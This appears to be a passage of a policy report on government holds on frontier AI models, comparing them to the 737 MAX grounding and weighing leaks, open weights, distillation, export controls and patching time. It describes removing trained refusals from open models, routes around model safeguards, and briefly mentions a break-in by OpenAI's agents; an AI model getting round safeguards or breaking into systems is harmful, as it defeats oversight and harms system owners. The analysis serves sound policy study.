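Aviation regulators have managed a hold on one design used by many operators, the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airlines worldwide were flying nearly 400 of the aircraft. China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, the EU on March 12 and the United States on March 13.

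The regulators lifted their holds at different times. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted on November 18, 2020, Brazil a week later, Canada and the EU in January 2021, and Australia in February. China approved the design changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume scheduled passenger flights until January 2023. The regulators also set different conditions. Canada and the EU let pilots silence a distracting false alarm by a method the FAA had not adopted, and the EU temporarily barred the aircraft from certain precision landings.

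After approving the new design, the FAA still required airlines to install the new software, change some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers in each aircraft before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training. The FAA also inspected newly built aircraft individually before certifying them.

For Heron, approving Alder's new filter would be like approving the redesign, and somebody would still have to check that the Ohio company and the laboratory had installed it. The published terms of Fable 5's return did not require such a check at each cloud company. In a simple version of the check, testers would send the same secret set of attacks to every host through every route.

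Authorities can also disagree, as the comparison with aircraft shows. An aircraft flying from Toronto to Paris in the week between the Canadian and European decisions would have needed permission from both authorities. If American regulators released Heron on July 1 and European regulators released it on July 20, the Ohio company could serve customers in Seattle but not Lyon for 19 days. Alder could add any filter the European regulators required to Heron everywhere, which would be simple but would impose European conditions on American users. It could instead run two versions, but that would complicate every later check.

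Models are harder to control than aircraft in that a holder can copy one overnight, and the copies have no serial number, registered owner or maintenance log. A register of holders would supply some of that information, but only for copies whose holders reported them.

One country's hold can also interrupt another country's review. Bracy reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British researchers had been studying the suspended model. An order barring all foreign persons would also shut out the European Commission's testers if they were examining the same model. The order should exempt named foreign testing bodies, which might find evidence that helps end the hold.

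### Europe's dependence on a US decision

European politicians from many parties called the June order a "kill switch". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

The French law professor Théodore Christakis disputes the kill-switch reading in *The Anthropic episode*. He points out that Americans lost the models too and that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw them for everyone. He thinks the order mentioned foreigners because export law was the quickest tool available and could not easily reach Americans at home. He still criticises the result because the order covered a French defender of a power grid but not an American criminal.

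His explanation fits the first two weeks well, but it fits the period from June 26 to June 30 less well, because the Commerce Department let American institutions use Mythos 5 again while European organisations had to wait. The department may have started with the users it knew best, but Europeans could reasonably conclude that they would come last in a partial release.

European researchers agreed that the dependence was a problem but disagreed on how to reduce it. The Decoder reports that Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Mythos or Fable 5. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen notes that Europe lacks the large data centres and power supply it would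 need. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission conceded in its July action plan on AI and cybersecurity that companies mostly develop frontier capabilities outside the EU.

Businesses have been less alarmed. A researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* says most European firms still put performance and quick adoption ahead of sovereignty. For instance, the French defence company Thales had signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May for a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. The political effect has lasted longer. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) still described the episode as a source of European interest in AI sovereignty.

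Hosting an American model in Europe would not solve the problem by itself. AWS offered Fable 5 in Stockholm but revoked access in all regions in June at Anthropic's request. A European company with its own copy could keep the model running for longer, but US export rules can still apply to American technology abroad, so the company might have to choose between obeying US law and serving its customers. Contracts are also limited, because Anthropic cannot promise to disobey its own government, but they could guarantee notice, a tested substitute and help with moving to it. Only the US government could agree in advance to keep allied defenders on the approved list during a hold.

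## Can a hold reach copies outside the developer's control?

An order against Heron can reach Alder, the Ohio cloud company and the national laboratory because officials know who they are. It can do much less about people officials can't identify who have downloaded or stolen the weights, or about a rival whose own model has the same ability.

| Copy | What an order can still stop | What continues |
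|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Official downloads, and use by companies that obey the law | Every copy that people have already saved |
| Stolen or leaked weights | The same, and the thief if police can find him | Copies whose holders stay hidden |
| A model distilled from Heron | Further questions to Heron | Training on the answers already collected |
| A model that a rival trained independently | Nothing, unless the order names that model too | The rival's model |

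### Published weights

Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, under a licence that let anyone copy and change them. About a day later they took the model down, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already saved the files and soon put them back on Hugging Face. By withdrawing the model, the researchers ended official downloads and warned careful companies, but they did not stop anyone from using it.

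One saved copy is enough to defeat a withdrawal, and the risk that someone will repost the model is far higher after a public release than with 50 known holders. If 1,000 people download a model and each independently has a 1% chance of reposting it, at least one almost certainly will.

Hugging Face, the main public library of models, grew from over 300,000 collections of model files in August 2023 to 2.9 million in July 2026. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and built family trees from the parent models that uploaders had declared. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms, so a condition in a developer's licence may be missing from the licences of models a generation or two later.

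These trees are incomplete. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent, and offers a way to trace their parentage from the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, its tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes, roughly 1% to 2% of the file, and compares this sample with samples from other models. A hosting site could use such a tool to find derivatives of Heron under other names. The paper's main concern is false accusations, which would matter a great deal if a match led to automatic removal.

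10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models whose uploaders had deliberately removed the trained refusals. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates. It found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed versions. Most of the people who compressed models had not made any themselves, so a model could remain available after its maker left. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a tool appeared in late 2025 that reduced the work to one command.

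The researchers did not remove any models to see how many copies survived, and they counted uploads rather than distinct sets of weights. Many of the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so a frontier model might spread more slowly. But three accounts had made 52% of the compressed versions, so a hosting site could intervene by targeting a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, though 10a Labs does not give the reason.

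### Leaked and stolen weights

Meta announced its LLaMA models on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, for non-commercial use. On March 3, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices, and later that month GitHub removed a popular tool for downloading the weights, but the files kept circulating.

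Meta's efforts may have partly worked, because the licence gave law-abiding companies a reason not to build products on the leaked files, but they did little to slow experiments. On March 13 a Stanford team announced Alpaca, which it had made for under $600 by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The team soon closed its public demonstration, citing the cost and weak content filters, but it had already published the training examples and code, which other people used to make their own versions. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the next generation.

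A leak can also start with a customer. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. A watermark helps a developer enforce its contracts with holders, but it does not let the developer recover the file.

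Authorities have one advantage with stolen weights that they lack with published ones, because the person who has them had no permission to take them. In extraordinary cases, US trade-secret law lets a court order the seizure of stolen material to stop it from spreading. The advantage may not last, since information that everyone can get is no longer a secret. An authority that learns of a theft from Alder therefore has to act within hours, while there may still be only one stolen copy.

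### Models with the same ability

A hold that closes Heron also stops rivals from distilling it, at least until it returns, but the hold cannot recall answers they have already collected. Developers can make collection harder without a hold. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic blocked one method of extracting the model's reasoning by stopping users from editing the record of a conversation.

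Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. In July the British and American testing institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking the Chrome browser. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the closed models' filters had blocked the answers Kimi K3 needed to learn from, but Moonshot rejects that explanation.

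A developer can also add a dangerous ability to weights that are already public. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June and made GLM-5.3 from it by post-training alone, mostly practice on simulated tasks. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, the test used for Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Z.AI had wanted the model to find more flaws, but it also became much better at exploiting them. An order against GLM-5.3 would have left GLM-5.2 on thousands of computers, and anyone with enough computing power and skill could still have tried the same kind of training on it.

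### California's answer in SB 1047

California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Before they began training a model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown." Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not switch off other people's copies. The final text limited the duty to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

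Limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled was sensible, because a duty to shut down every copy would in effect have banned open weights. But it also meant that once a developer published a model, the duty no longer covered most copies. The bill addressed that danger before release, by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, which might have stopped a few large copies outside the developer's control.

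### Before and after publication

A hold can keep a model's weights with the developer and a few known holders if it is imposed before publication, but after that it mainly affects people who would have obeyed a warning. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that release permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

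The same page lists the benefits of open weights, which include privacy, low cost and a model that its supplier cannot change or discontinue. After June, it is easy to see why that last benefit matters. A French hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model could keep using it despite a sudden American order, but so could an attacker with the same files.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but withheld the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners would get access in the meantime, though *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model on Z.AI's paid services. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

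The company used part of this period to strengthen the model's safeguards. This probably achieved little, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, according to NIST (2026), the parent body of CAISI. Early access for defenders was more useful, but two weeks was a short time to fix flaws. Z.AI says its models had found 2,436 of them in 269 projects, and volunteers maintain many such projects in their spare time.

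Z.AI also attached a condition to the weights. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that some companies offering the model as a service must pass a Z.AI security review if their revenue exceeds a threshold. The condition can bind a large hosting company but won't stop criminals, who will ignore it.

If Alder wanted to publish Heron's weights, a staged opening could give defenders more time:

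1. In March, water companies and security firms use Heron through Alder's service and repair their pump controllers.
2. In May, the public gets access through the same service, and Alder can still withdraw it.
3. In July, testers remove Heron's refusals and train it to attack. Alder publishes the weights only if this altered version adds little to what existing open models offer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports that final test, because anyone can retrain a published model. It describes weights that resist harmful retraining as a research goal, not a finished safeguard. Publishing everything in March would help researchers and small companies sooner but give up the chance to learn from two reversible stages.

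The US government could not have ordered Z.AI to follow such a plan in China. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House told American companies on August 4 that its voluntary testing framework would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. Reddie explains that an earlier export rule also excluded open weights because nobody could contain them after publication. China may have more power here. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that China requires a security assessment before a public AI service opens, though publishing a file is not the same as running a service.

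### The remaining levers

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Other laws depend on similar points of control:

| Lever | What it can do | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove a model and search for its derivatives | Other sites, file sharing and private copies |
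| Cloud companies | Refuse to offer the model, and close suspicious accounts | A rented server on which the customer installs the model |
| Large chip clusters | Slow the training of new models | Rented foreign clusters, smuggled chips and more efficient training |
| App stores | Remove apps built on the model | Websites, and apps already installed |
| Liability for users | Deter companies with assets and a reputation | Attackers who hide or live abroad |

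Hosting sites have the most influence over casual users. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended models that don't refuse requests, and classified a quarter of the projects as openly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the projects mentioned Ollama, a service that downloads and starts a model with one command, while only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. If Ollama removed a model, many of these projects would stop working for new users until someone changed the download address. That would inconvenience amateurs more than it would a skilled group that already had the files.

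Chip controls are much better at preventing training than use. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which is too much for most laptops but not for a rented server. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who needs so little computing power is hard to find among a cloud company's ordinary customers. Limits on training can also be evaded. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

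App stores can only remove the most convenient way to use a model. South Korea's hold on DeepSeek, for instance, left the DeepSeek website and model weights available. Liability might do more to deter businesses, because a bank would be very unlikely to use a model that exposed it to fines. But attackers already break the law when they enter someone else's computer, so a second offence for using a banned model would add little deterrence.

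US officials have considered acting against individual models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred this to a general ban on Chinese open models. The same report says Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions. Both compete with these cheaper models, so officials should check the companies' warnings independently. By mid-October, the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

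### How much time can a hold buy?

If a closed model goes on hold, attackers can wait for an open-weight model that can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that this wait would average about four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better on a combined score from many benchmarks. The wait grows to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the leading model's.

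Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't release some of their best models, so the comparison leaves those out.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran few such simulations and they had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap could be a little smaller.

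By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The July estimate came from a different group using different tests, so the two estimates don't prove that the gap had widened. Neither shows how soon an open model will match a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's.

The time a hold buys also depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose an open equivalent of Heron will appear *L* days after Heron's release. If its developer trains it independently, a hold that begins on release day and lasts *h* days delays attackers by at most

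min(h, L)

If a rival working independently would release a comparable open model four months after Heron, an 18-day hold delays access to Heron's capabilities by up to 18 days, but a one-year hold delays it by only about 120. A rival that depends on distilling Heron cannot start until Heron returns, so a longer hold also delays the open model. Most rivals probably combine independent work with distillation.

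### Patching or moving elsewhere

A short delay is useful if defenders repair their systems in that time. Suppose owners fix 1% of the remaining vulnerable water-pump controllers each day while they can use Heron to find and check repairs, but only 0.25% a day without it. These invented rates give the following results:

| Days before attackers get the ability | Still vulnerable if defenders keep Heron | Still vulnerable if they lose it |
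|---|---|---|
| 18 | 83% | 96% |
| 120 | 30% | 74% |
| 210 | 12% | 59% |

An eighteen-day hold achieves little in either case. A four-month hold could achieve a great deal, but only if defenders keep the model and the repairs reach users. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A software developer who publishes a repair two weeks before delivering it may be helping attackers in the meantime.

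The opposing view is that a hold drives users to models that nobody supervises. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free from borders. They also cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, where Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The hold may have influenced Z.AI's timing and advertising, but the company must have trained the model earlier. The growth on OpenRouter took more than a year, so it does not show how many customers left because of an order that had lasted under three weeks.

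Moving to an open model is not dangerous in itself. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted there, replies that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

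The two views differ most over which users switch to open models. An attacker who switches from Fable 5 to an open model escapes Anthropic's filters and records, and the authorities lose a chance to detect him. An accountant who switches creates no such risk, and she would have no reason to switch if the hold covered only the dangerous function. The attacker still would, but he would have to accept a weaker model until open models caught up.
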